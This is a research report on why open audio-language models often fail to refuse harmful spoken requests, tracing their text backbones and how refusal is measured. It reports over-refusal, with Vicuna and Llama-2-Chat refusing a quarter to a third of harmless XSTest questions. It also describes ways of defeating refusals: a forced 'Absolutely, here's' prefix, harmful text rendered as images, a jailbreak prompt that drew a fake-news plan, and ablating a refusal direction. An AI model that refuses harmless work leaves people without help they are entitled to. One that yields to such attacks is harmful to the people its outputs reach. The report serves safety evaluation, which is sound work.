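# Weak refusals in audio-language models: lost in speech training, or never present in the text model?

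## How a speech model is built on a text model, and why its refusals may be weak

An audio-language model ("speech model" for short) is a language model that takes audio, usually speech, as input and answers in text or speech. Most open speech models began as text models that their developers then trained to take audio. In *SALMONN*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Vicuna, a text chatbot with 13 billion parameters, in this way. The resulting model, also called SALMONN, transcribes speech, describes sounds and answers questions about a recording.

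Suppose someone asks SALMONN out loud how to manufacture illegal drugs, and it starts listing steps. Vicuna, the text model SALMONN is built on, may have refused such questions in writing and lost that tendency during audio training. Or Vicuna may have seldom refused them to begin with, so the audio training had little to remove. The spoken exchange would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how developers build a speech model and what researchers count when they report that it fails to refuse.

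### Encoder, connector and backbone

The text model at the core of a speech model is its backbone. In front of it sit an audio encoder and a connector, which the literature mostly calls a modality adapter. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, give a general formula for the design, which in simplified notation is

$$t' = \mathrm{Backbone}\big(\mathrm{Connector}(\mathrm{Encoder}(s)),\ \mathrm{Embed}(x)\big)$$

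Here $s$ is the recording, $x$ is any typed text that comes with it, and $t'$ is the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. The model appends $t'$ to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete.

The encoder turns the sound wave into a series of vectors. SALMONN has two encoders, one from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and one called BEATs for sounds other than speech. They produce 50 vectors per second, far more than a text model needs for the few words a person says in that time, and Vicuna was not trained on vectors like these. The connector reduces their number and converts them to the format of Vicuna's word embeddings. SALMONN's connector is a Q-Former, a small network with trainable "query" vectors that extract information from the encoders' output. It produces one vector for about every third of a second of audio, so Vicuna receives a 30-second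 clip as 88 vectors. Some speech models use a single linear layer as the connector instead.

A speech model's refusals come from its backbone, because only the backbone produces words. In the older alternative, a pipeline, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and an unmodified text model answers it. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) includes two such pipelines as baselines in its comparison of voice assistants. Apart from transcription errors, a pipeline refuses exactly what its text model refuses. A speech model's refusals may differ from those of the text model it was built on, because its backbone works from the connector's vectors instead of written words, and because the developers may have changed the backbone.

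Some systems instead convert speech into discrete tokens and add those to the backbone's vocabulary. OpenAI and Google have not published how they built the audio models behind GPT-4o and Gemini. But open systems still usually adapt a text model, and *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) describes current speech models as encoders and adaptation modules attached to pretrained language models.

### Frozen, low-rank and full training

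Speech adaptation means all the training that turns the backbone into a speech model. Some developers let this training change much more of the backbone than others do.

The most cautious choice is to leave the text model's weights unchanged. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) describes such a model. It keeps a Whisper encoder and an 8-billion-parameter Llama derivative frozen, and mainly trains a Q-Former between them.

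Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights in place and adds a small trainable correction. Where the backbone had a weight matrix $W$, the speech model computes with

$$W + c\,BA$$

in which $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and $c$ is a scaling factor. The saving is large. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while at rank 8 (eight columns in $B$, eight rows in $A$) the correction has 65,536. Tang and colleagues used rank 8 on two of the matrices in each of Vicuna's attention layers. Together with the connector this came to about 33 million trainable parameters, 0.24% of SALMONN.

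Finally, developers can train the backbone's own weights. In *Qwen-Audio*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2023) first trained the audio encoder while keeping the text model, Qwen-7B, frozen. They then froze the encoder and trained the text model on 20,000 instruction examples, some with audio and some with text only, to produce Qwen-Audio-Chat.

If the backbone is frozen, a typed request gets the same reply as before speech training, provided the prompt format is the same, because the weights that process it have not changed. The model can still fail to refuse a spoken request if the connector's vectors do not affect the backbone as the written words would. Some LoRA designs also preserve the original replies to typed requests. In *Granite-speech* (2025), for example, the text model can run on its own when the prompt contains no audio.

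Otherwise the refusal itself is at risk, and the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (2025) reports that LoRA preserves a backbone's text abilities better than full training does. Yet *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) went down to rank 2, because larger corrections made the language model deviate too far from its earlier behaviour. Tang and colleagues found that SALMONN, after training heavily on transcription and captioning, sometimes ignored its instructions and gave irrelevant replies, as if the user had asked for a transcript. Lowering the LoRA scaling factor $c$ restored longer and more varied answers, with somewhat worse performance on the tasks it had trained on. If speech training can suppress the ability to tell a story, it could presumably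 suppress a refusal too.

### Where speech adaptation starts

Text models go through several stages of training, and developers often publish the weights from more than one of them.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base checkpoint, which continues text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant. Instruction tuning then fine-tunes it on instructions paired with good answers. In safety training, the developer deliberately trains the model to refuse harmful requests, for instance with written examples of refusals or with preference training, where the model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Instruction tuning and safety training often overlap. In this report, a safety-trained model is a chat model that has been through safety training.

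Speech adaptation can begin after any of these stages. Qwen-Audio starts from the pretrained Qwen-7B. SALMONN starts from Vicuna, a base model fine-tuned on another chatbot's conversations. LLaMA-Omni, one of the assistants in VoiceBench, starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta trained to refuse.

The term "pretrained backbone" in a speech paper doesn't show at which stage of its training the text model was adapted to audio, so a reader can infer almost nothing from it about whether that model refused. Arora and colleagues count any training the text model had before it was trained on audio as "pre-training" of the speech model, including instruction tuning and preference training. Tang and colleagues call Vicuna "pre-trained" though it already follows instructions, while Chu and colleagues use the word for Qwen-7B, which had only learned to continue text.

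The original text model does not fully determine whether a speech model refuses, because speech developers can also teach refusals themselves. Arora and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio went through preference training, although they describe its purpose as improving responses in general. SALMONN's instruction tuning appears not to have included refusals. Tang and colleagues list twelve tasks with about 2.3 million examples, from phone recognition to questions about music, and none involves declining a request.

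### How researchers test for refusal

Researchers usually test a model by giving it a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Two sets recur in work on speech models, both written for other purposes.

AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper on automated attacks against text chatbots. It contains 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions (the version that speech researchers use has 520). The requests are blunt, and according to the paper, most safety-trained models refuse them when a user simply asks. AdvBench is therefore good for exposing a model that refuses hardly anything, but less useful for comparing two models that both refuse some requests.

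The FigStep questions come from *FigStep* (2023), which turned harmful text into pictures to get it past vision-language models. The set has 50 questions on each of ten topics, according to *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (2024). Not all of them call for a refusal; one asks whether a headache is a sign of a brain tumour. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) dropped the legal, financial and health topics for its tests of speech models and kept the 350 questions on the other seven, which include fraud, malware and hate speech. Some of these are still debatable, such as one on how to produce adult content commercially, which is legal in many countries.

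Researchers convert the text to speech with a synthesiser. Chen and colleagues first had GPT-4o rewrite the AdvBench requests to be easy to pronounce, and the recordings average just under five seconds. They gave the assistants speech alone, whereas Yang and colleagues added the typed line "Please generate detailed steps for the question in the audio." That line encourages the assistant to answer, so the results of the two tests are not interchangeable.

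Researchers must also decide what counts as a refusal. A simple method is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The share of harmful requests that the model declines is its refusal rate. Another method is to have a second language model judge whether each reply is harmful. The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is the attack success rate, although the "attack" may be just the request itself. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, because phrase matching checks only the surface wording of a reply. They counted an attack as successful only if their judge, GPT-4o, found that the reply both followed the request and provided harmful information.

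The two methods can disagree on the same reply:

| Reply to a harmful request | Phrase search | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" | refusal | not harmful |
| Usable instructions | no refusal | harmful |
| An apology, then usable instructions | refusal | harmful |
| Something irrelevant or garbled | no refusal | not harmful |

The bottom row, a non-answer that neither refuses nor helps, causes the most trouble with speech models. It makes a model look unsafe under phrase search and safe under a judge. A weak model that misunderstands half of its spoken input can therefore get a low attack success rate under a judge without refusing anything. Judges also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.747 between its verdicts and human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They warn that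 false alarms may slightly inflate their figures.

A high refusal rate can be misleading, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Yang and colleagues therefore put each question to the model five times and counted in two ways. The rate by attempt is the share of all 1,750 replies that are harmful. The rate by question is the share of the 350 questions that get at least one harmful reply in five tries. Take a test with only two questions:

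- Question A: refused, refused, **answered**, refused, refused
- Question B: refused, refused, refused, refused, refused

One reply in ten is harmful, so the rate by attempt is 10%. One question in two got a harmful reply, so the rate by question is 50%. The rate by question is never lower than the rate by attempt, and the two are equal only when every question gets either five harmful replies or none. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of a harmful reply, the expected rate by question would be $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. Both rates are legitimate, but comparing one model's rate by question with another's rate by attempt could show a large difference between models that behave identically.

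### Lost in training, or never there

The first explanation is that the backbone refused and speech adaptation damaged the refusal. Yang and colleagues take this view of the Qwen speech models, writing that the backbone's safety "is diluted during the multimodal training". *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) proposes a mechanism for a similar case, in which a finished speech model is fine-tuned further on harmless audio. Under this mechanism, the refusals come from text-only safety training and have not been reinforced with audio, and LoRA updates in the late layers of the language model are enough to suppress them.

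On the second explanation, the text model had few refusals to lose. Yang and colleagues also suggest this for the other speech models in the same study, noting that Vicuna is not a safety-aligned model. So the disagreement is mostly about which explanation fits which speech model, and how much each contributes. A text model might refuse only some harmful requests, then lose some of those refusals during speech training. Work on ordinary question answering, such as *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025), also distinguishes what a speech model has forgotten from what it merely does worse when the question is spoken.

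If speech training removed the refusals, the training recipe is at fault, and other developers who follow it should expect the same loss even when they start from a text model that refuses reliably. If the text model never had them, the mistake was choosing that model and adding no safety training afterwards, and the recipe may be harmless. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between speech models. If one connector is attached to Vicuna and another to a safety-trained Llama, the gap in attack success may be due entirely to the text models.

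The two explanations also call for different remedies. Arora and colleagues describe two common protections against forgetting, which are mixing earlier training data back in and training on replies that the original text model generated. Both preserve the backbone's existing behavior, so they would also preserve any tendency to answer harmful questions. Similarly, setting $c$ to zero in SALMONN undoes the LoRA correction and gives a typed request Vicuna's own reply, which is an improvement only if Vicuna would have refused.

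## What it means for a text model never to have been safety-trained

Yang and colleagues call Vicuna a model without safety alignment, which fairly describes how its developers trained it. But Vicuna refuses nearly every AdvBench request when a user types it. A text model can pick up refusals that nobody meant to teach it, from the web or from another chatbot, so its training history is not enough to establish how it behaves. The history is easier to establish than the behavior because developers publish at least some of it.

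### Three training histories

Qwen-Audio starts from Qwen-7B, a base checkpoint from Alibaba. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes training Qwen-7B on 2.4 trillion tokens from web pages, encyclopedias, books and code. It describes no pretraining step meant to teach refusal.

Qwen-7B's pretraining data differed from a plain sample of the internet in two ways. Bai and colleagues filtered it partly with models that identify potentially offensive or inappropriate content, and they added "high-quality instruction data" because earlier work had found that this improves performance. Filtering out text about explosives may make a model's instructions for building them worse, but it doesn't add examples of anyone refusing to give such instructions. The instruction data could have contained such examples, but Bai and colleagues don't say whether it did.

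Vicuna is an imitation-tuned model: its fine-tuning data came from another chatbot. The release post, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), describes the recipe of the academic group that built it. The group took Meta's LLaMA and fine-tuned it on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. The model learned only from the chatbot's side of each conversation, with a loss that can be written as

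$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{ChatGPT's replies}} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the user's words. This loss treats a refusal like any other reply. If a user asked ChatGPT for something harmful and ChatGPT declined, Vicuna learned to decline in that spot, and if ChatGPT complied, Vicuna learned to comply. At no point did anyone rate Vicuna's own answers for safety.

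LMSYS also removed "some inappropriate or low-quality samples" from the conversations, without explaining what counted as inappropriate. This may have removed vile responses from ChatGPT, but it may also have removed examples of ChatGPT declining vile requests, which would have been useful for training. LMSYS did not plan to release the dataset, so outsiders can't count the refusals in it. The group wrote that Vicuna "has not been sufficiently optimized to guarantee safety". It used OpenAI's moderation tool to screen users' messages in its online demo, but a speech developer who downloads Vicuna's weights does not get that screening.

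Later versions follow the same pattern. According to LMSYS's model card, *vicuna 7b v1.5*, version 1.5 starts from Llama 2 and again uses supervised fine-tuning, on about 125,000 ShareGPT conversations. Other imitation-tuned models have a similar history. *Lion* (2023) describes a model of the same name, distilled from ChatGPT, and states that it learns to avoid undesired behaviour by imitating ChatGPT and not from human feedback, so its developers were relying on it to learn refusals from ChatGPT.

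Developers of safety-trained models collected data for that training. For Qwen-7B-Chat, Bai and colleagues annotated conversations "related to safety concerns such as violence, bias, and pornography" and included them in supervised fine-tuning. They also describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training in which the chat model learns to produce replies that a second model scores highly, but their human evaluation includes the 7-billion-parameter chat model only in its supervised version. It is unclear how many of the fine-tuning examples concerned safety, and Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* that the developers published no comprehensive safety evaluation or policy for the model.

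Meta documented much more for Llama-2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how trained annotators wrote harmful prompts and demonstrated safe replies, which Meta used to fine-tune the model. Meta then ran a round of RLHF for safety using adversarial prompts, which are phrased to get past a refusal. To see what this round added, Meta compared two intermediate versions of the model, one trained with the adversarial prompts and one without. The version trained with them scored higher overall on Meta's safety reward model, and fewer of its replies scored near zero. In a separate experiment, Meta kept about 0.9 million helpfulness examples fixed and increased the number of safety examples from none to about 0.1 million.

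So models called "safety-trained" can have had very different amounts of safety training. The Qwen2 chat models also qualify, but *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists safety last among the seven skills covered by the more than 500,000 instruction examples used in their supervised fine-tuning.

The label "base" is also getting looser. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests adding safety data between pretraining and chat tuning. With mid-training data generated by the model itself, the average attack success rate of a chat-tuned Qwen3-1.7B across nine benchmarks fell from 30.3% to 12.5%. But for Qwen3-4B, mid-training data from a Claude model raised the average slightly, from 12.1% to 14.9%. A developer could publish a checkpoint from just after such a stage, and a speech team might well call it a base model. Qwen-7B is from 2023, and its documentation gives no sign of such a stage.

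### Base checkpoints refuse too

A base model has never had the job of an assistant, and the usual assumption was that refusal comes entirely from later fine-tuning. In 2024 a small group of interpretability researchers tested this directly. They gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models and to a chat model made from each:

- Qwen 1.5 0.5B and its official chat version
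- Gemma 2 9B, from Google, and its official chat version
- LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.1

Each model always picked its most probable next token, so it gave one fixed reply to each request. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases at the start of the reply. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

The base models received text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. If the user has just asked for something criminal, a refusal is a plausible next line. A model can produce one without any policy against crime if its training text included some examples of how people and assistants respond to such requests.

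The refusal rate of a base model therefore depends on the layout of the prompt, known as the template. A chat model has an official template, which its developer used in training, but a base model has none, so the researchers had to choose one. Qwen's base model worked with the official Qwen chat template. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they changed the label on the reply from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA, they left out Vicuna's system prompt, an opening line describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", because it might have caused the refusals by itself.

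In an informal follow-up, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests when the template had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when Vicuna's system prompt was added. The weights were the same both times, so strictly speaking, a base checkpoint has a refusal rate only for a given template.

An obvious objection is that recent "base" models may have learned to refuse from chatbots. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people posted its replies across the web, and later pretraining data included them. Some developers also add model-written text deliberately. *Qwen2 Technical Report* describes using earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text, as well as including instruction data. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe utterances, which may have removed examples of people answering harmful requests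 and left refusals as a larger share of the remaining responses. The researchers acknowledged that they knew little about how Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were pretrained.

The researchers checked this with LLaMA 1 7B, because Meta collected all of its web data before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the requests. Vicuna, made from the same base, refused with long, moralising explanations, while LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, and were often claims not to understand or not to know how. The researchers called LLaMA's responses "incompetent refusals". One guess is that they arise because some version of "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how" is very common online.

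LLaMA's result rules out the strong form of the objection, that base models refuse only because their training data included ChatGPT output. Chatbot text could well still explain why Qwen's and Gemma's refusals read so much like a chat model's. But LLaMA is also older and less capable than the other two, which might explain the difference instead, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations with only three models.

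Incompetent refusals can mislead studies of speech models. A phrase search counts "I can't do that, I don't know how" as a refusal. If a developer trains the base model to follow spoken instructions and it stops giving such answers, its refusal rate will drop. Speech adaptation will then appear to have removed a safeguard, when it has only made the model better at answering questions of every kind.

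The experiment did not include Qwen-7B, and Qwen 1.5 0.5B is a later model about a fourteenth the size, so these results don't give a refusal rate for Qwen-7B. In separate tests, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of a sample of 100 AdvBench requests, compared with 98% for Meta's chat version. Given that 21%, Pythia's 13% and LLaMA's half, zero seems a poor guess for Qwen-7B, but so does any specific higher figure.

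### Vicuna's copied refusals

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024), a study of vision-language models, tested two sizes of Vicuna alongside Llama-2-Chat as text-only baselines. The study ran AdvBench twice, first with the plain requests and then with a sentence after each request telling the model to answer with "Absolutely, here's". It also ran XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that look dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo.

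| Share of requests | Vicuna-v1.5-7B | Vicuna-v1.5-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain: not refused | 3.28% | 0.38% | 0% |
| AdvBench with added sentence: not refused | 69.42% | 49.81% | 7.50% |
| XSTest, unsafe questions: not refused | 9.5% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| XSTest, safe questions: refused | 26.0% | 24.8% | 31.6% |

On the plain requests, Vicuna is hard to tell from a safety-trained model. At 7 billion parameters, the gap between it and Llama-2-Chat is about 3 percentage points. The added four-word sentence widens the gap to 62 points. The FigStep questions, which are less blunt than AdvBench's, also draw many more harmful answers from Vicuna.

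The last row of the table shows that Vicuna refuses about a quarter of the harmless questions. So it has picked up ChatGPT's caution, along with some of its tendency to refuse needlessly, and seems to react partly to alarming words. Llama-2-Chat refuses slightly more of the harmless questions.

Zong and colleagues counted successful attacks by phrase search, so useless replies count as successes, which probably inflates the second row somewhat. But they scored Llama-2-Chat the same way, and it comes from the same Llama 2 family as the smaller Vicuna and has the same number of parameters. Comparing the two models is therefore close to a controlled comparison between imitation and safety training, except that Meta also used far more data on ordinary helpfulness.

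*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) partly explains why refusals that work so well on one test fail on the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's replies, including about 50,000 examples from ShareGPT. Crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on the broad imitation data did not raise scores on knowledge and coding benchmarks above the base model's.

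Training on narrower data worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues used about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling those in one factual benchmark, accuracy on that benchmark rose sharply. They concluded that imitation transfers the teacher model's style broadly, but transfers its abilities only where the data contains many examples of them.

Their result concerns factual questions, and extending it to refusals requires a small assumption. If it holds there, Vicuna should reliably refuse requests that resemble those ChatGPT refused in the shared conversations, as blunt requests for bombs or malware presumably do. Vicuna should also copy ChatGPT's wording, and it did when Pantazopoulos and colleagues asked Vicuna 13B how to spread fake news that incites violence. It declined with ChatGPT's stock phrase, "As an AI language model". When they put a jailbreak prompt before the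 same question, it produced a five-step plan.

The added sentence in the test by Zong and colleagues attacks a particular weak point. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the ones before:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first few words of a reply mostly determine whether it is a refusal. In ordinary ChatGPT transcripts, a reply that opens with "Absolutely, here's" almost always goes on to give what the user asked for. A model that has learned only from such transcripts is therefore unlikely to refuse once it has written that opening, and the transcripts also taught it to follow instructions like the one to write it. Llama-2-Chat was trained on prompts designed to get around its refusals. Vicuna's training data included failed attempts of this kind only by chance, where a ShareGPT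 user had tried a trick on ChatGPT and the attempt had failed.

Vicuna does refuse harmful requests, then, but only the kinds its training data happened to cover. This may be why researchers describe the same model in opposite terms. Yang and colleagues treat it as unaligned. Pantazopoulos and colleagues chose it partly because they believe its development included safety mechanisms, and they interpret its later failures as damage to guardrails. As evidence, they cite the filtering of ShareGPT conversations with OpenAI's moderation tool, but LMSYS's release post mentions that tool only for the demo. Even if that filtering took place, removing bad conversations is much less than what Meta did. Yang and colleagues are right about Vicuna's history, but the model does not answer harmful questions freely, as it refuses about 97% of the requests in AdvBench.

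### Whether the refusals share a mechanism

Two models can refuse equally often and still do it by different internal routes. The 2024 experiment and the one by Du and colleagues both looked for these routes, using a technique that finds a "refusal direction". The researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless instructions, records the internal vectors $h$ at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

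$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $r$ to the model's internal vectors should make it refuse harmless requests. Removing the component of every internal vector that lies along $r$ should stop it refusing harmful ones. With $\hat{r}$ for $r$ scaled to length 1, the removal is

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} h$$

If a direction taken from one model works in another, the two presumably share some of their machinery for refusing.

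The 2024 experiment was mostly on base models. Adding a refusal direction raised their refusals of harmful requests from 48% to over 88%, and directions from the chat models worked as well as the base models' own. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. The researchers concluded that in these two families, chat training mainly strengthens a mechanism already built in pretraining.

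Du and colleagues did the reverse, applying directions from base models to chat models. They computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and tested it on 100 of each. The table gives refusal rates for three chat models, where "own" means the direction came from the chat model itself and "base" means it came from that model's base checkpoint.

| Chat model | Harmful, untouched | Harmful, own removed | Harmful, base removed | Harmless, own added | Harmless, base added |
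|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

For Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction has little effect on the chat model. Du and colleagues also found that Llama's base and chat refusal directions differ greatly, and concluded that post-training changes the direction.

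They extend the same conclusion to Qwen, but their own figures support it less well. Removing the base direction cut Qwen's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing its own. That fits the 2024 reading better, at least for this one small model. There is also a weakness in the Llama result. The base direction hardly worked in the base model it came from, where removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. Some of its failure in the chat model may mean that it was a poor estimate to begin with. (Adding it did work in the base model, raising refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, so it wasn't noise either.)

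The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because one mostly tests chat directions in base models and the other mostly tests base directions in chat models. If a chat direction works in the base model, the base model already has some way of turning that signal into a refusal, but this doesn't show that the chat model still relies on whatever made the base model refuse. In Gemma, which appears in both experiments, the chat direction works in the base model, but the base direction does little in the chat model.

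The 2024 experiment showed the same one-way pattern in LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna, the pair most relevant to SALMONN's ancestry. Removing Vicuna's own direction stopped Vicuna from refusing, but removing LLaMA's direction did not. So although LLaMA already refused about half of the requests, fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations seems to have given Vicuna a largely new refusal mechanism, not just a stronger version of LLaMA's.

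This makes it risky to infer a chat model's refusal behavior from its base checkpoint, or vice versa. Even if Qwen-7B-Chat refuses reliably, we can't conclude much about Qwen-7B, the model that became Qwen-Audio.

"Never safety-trained" is therefore best used only to describe a model's training history, which can be checked against its developer's documents. As far as those documents show, it applies to Qwen-7B and Vicuna. How often either model refuses has to be measured, using the same requests and template as for the speech model, and preferably a harder test than plain AdvBench.

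## Which text checkpoint each open speech model started from

To find out how speech training affected a model's refusals, a researcher has to test its parent checkpoint, the exact text model whose weights the speech model started from. A closely related model is a poor substitute because its safety training may differ. For example, Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat share an architecture, but Alibaba trained only the chat model on conversations about safety.

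Developers usually name the text checkpoint their speech model started from, though often imprecisely, and other researchers sometimes name a different one. The evidence for Qwen-Audio's starting checkpoint is better than for most models.

### Qwen-Audio

In their main text, Chu and colleagues write that they initialised the language model with "pre-trained weights derived from Qwen-7B". This leaves some room for doubt. People also use "Qwen-7B" as shorthand for the whole family, and one stated aim of the project was "preserving the textual conversational abilities", which a base checkpoint barely has. Their list of training settings is more specific, because it gives the starting point of each component in both stages of training:

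| | Audio pretraining | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder starts from | Whisper-large-v2 | Encoder from the first stage |
| Language model starts from | Qwen-7B | Qwen-7B |
| Component trained | Encoder | Language model |
| Training steps | 500,000 | 8,000 |
| Batch size | 120 | 128 |

The two entries for the language model are consistent. Chu and colleagues froze it during audio pretraining, so its weights were still those of Qwen-7B when instruction tuning began. They probably did not swap in Qwen-7B-Chat at that point, because the list distinguishes between the two versions of the encoder and would presumably have included a new language model too. An encoder trained for 500,000 steps with Qwen-7B might also have worked less well with different weights.

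Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen-7B-Chat both descend from Qwen-7B, but neither descends from the other, so Qwen-Audio-Chat's weights contain none of the fine-tuning that produced Qwen-7B-Chat. Qwen-Audio-Chat got its chat behaviour from whatever Qwen-7B learned in pretraining and from 20,000 instruction examples. Training ran for 8,000 steps of 128 examples each, which is about a million examples, or roughly 50 passes through the set if both figures count examples in the same way. The model probably fits those examples very closely.

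Most of the training examples seem to concern audio. Chu and colleagues wrote demonstrations for each audio task by hand, then had GPT-3.5 generate more questions and answers from the text labels of recordings. In their sample conversation, the user asks what a speaker says and then what mood the speaker is in. They also added audio dialogues and some text-only instructions, but mention no safety examples.

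If any refusals got into the training data, they most likely came from the text-only instructions. The paper doesn't give the source of those instructions, but reusing the safety conversations from Qwen-7B-Chat's training would have been easy, because Alibaba already had them and Chu also co-wrote *Qwen Technical Report*.

Qwen-Audio-Chat could therefore refuse much less than Qwen-7B-Chat without having lost any refusals. We would expect this if Alibaba fine-tuned the same base checkpoint on two datasets and only one of them covered safety. Yang and colleagues' explanation, that multimodal training diluted the backbone's safety, applies to this model only to the extent that Qwen-7B itself refused.

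### Ten speech models and their parents

The next table gives the same information for ten open speech models, including several voice assistants that also reply in speech.

| Speech model | Parent checkpoint | Kind of parent | Backbone weights changed in speech adaptation | Safety data the developers describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen-7B | Base | All, in instruction tuning only | None |
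| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | Base, probably | Unclear | None, but preference data of unknown content |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B, version unclear | Imitation-tuned | None; a LoRA correction added | None |
| SpeechGPT | LLaMA-13B | Base | All, then a LoRA correction | None, but general chat data |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Safety-trained | All, apparently | None |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5B to 14B | Safety-trained, probably | – | – |
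| DiVA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Safety-trained | None | None |
| Mini-Omni | Qwen2-0.5B (doubtful) | Base, if the name is literal | All, in the last stage | Anthropic's preference data |
| VITA | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 (doubtful) | Base, if the name is literal | – | – |
| Moshi | Helium (doubtful) | Unclear | – | – |

A dash marks a point that still needs checking against the developers' papers. The same check is still needed for the parent text checkpoints of many newer models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio, GLM-4-Voice, Step-Audio 2, MiMo-Audio, Voxtral, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

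Only LLaMA-Omni, LLaMA-Omni 2 and DiVA started from text checkpoints whose developers probably trained them to refuse. Speech adaptation could therefore have damaged deliberate safety training in these three models, but in Qwen-Audio-Chat, SALMONN and SpeechGPT it could have damaged only refusals that the text checkpoint had learned by accident or copied from ChatGPT.

### Preference training in Qwen2-Audio

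In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) state that Qwen2-Audio "still incorporates" Qwen-7B, and they cite the 2023 report on Alibaba's first generation of Qwen text models, although the name Qwen2-Audio suggests the second generation, Qwen2. They give the total size as 8.2 billion parameters, which is slightly less than the sum of Qwen-7B's 7.7 billion and the about 0.64 billion that an encoder like Qwen-Audio's adds. This may just be a different way of counting, and it doesn't outweigh an explicit statement.

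The bigger difference from Qwen-Audio is in the later training. After audio pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, Chu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate scoring model. Each example consists of an input $x$ that includes audio, a reply $y_w$ that human annotators marked as good, and a reply $y_l$ that they marked as bad. The loss for one example is

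$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model makes the good reply more likely, relative to the copy, than the bad one.

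If $x$ is a spoken request for bomb-making instructions, $y_w$ a refusal and $y_l$ a list of steps, this loss directly teaches the model to refuse harmful spoken requests, but it doesn't if all the examples are about music and emotions. Chu and colleagues write that DPO improved factuality and "adherence to desired behavior", which could include refusals, but they don't describe the preference examples any further. They describe the supervised data only in terms of its quality and complexity, not its content.

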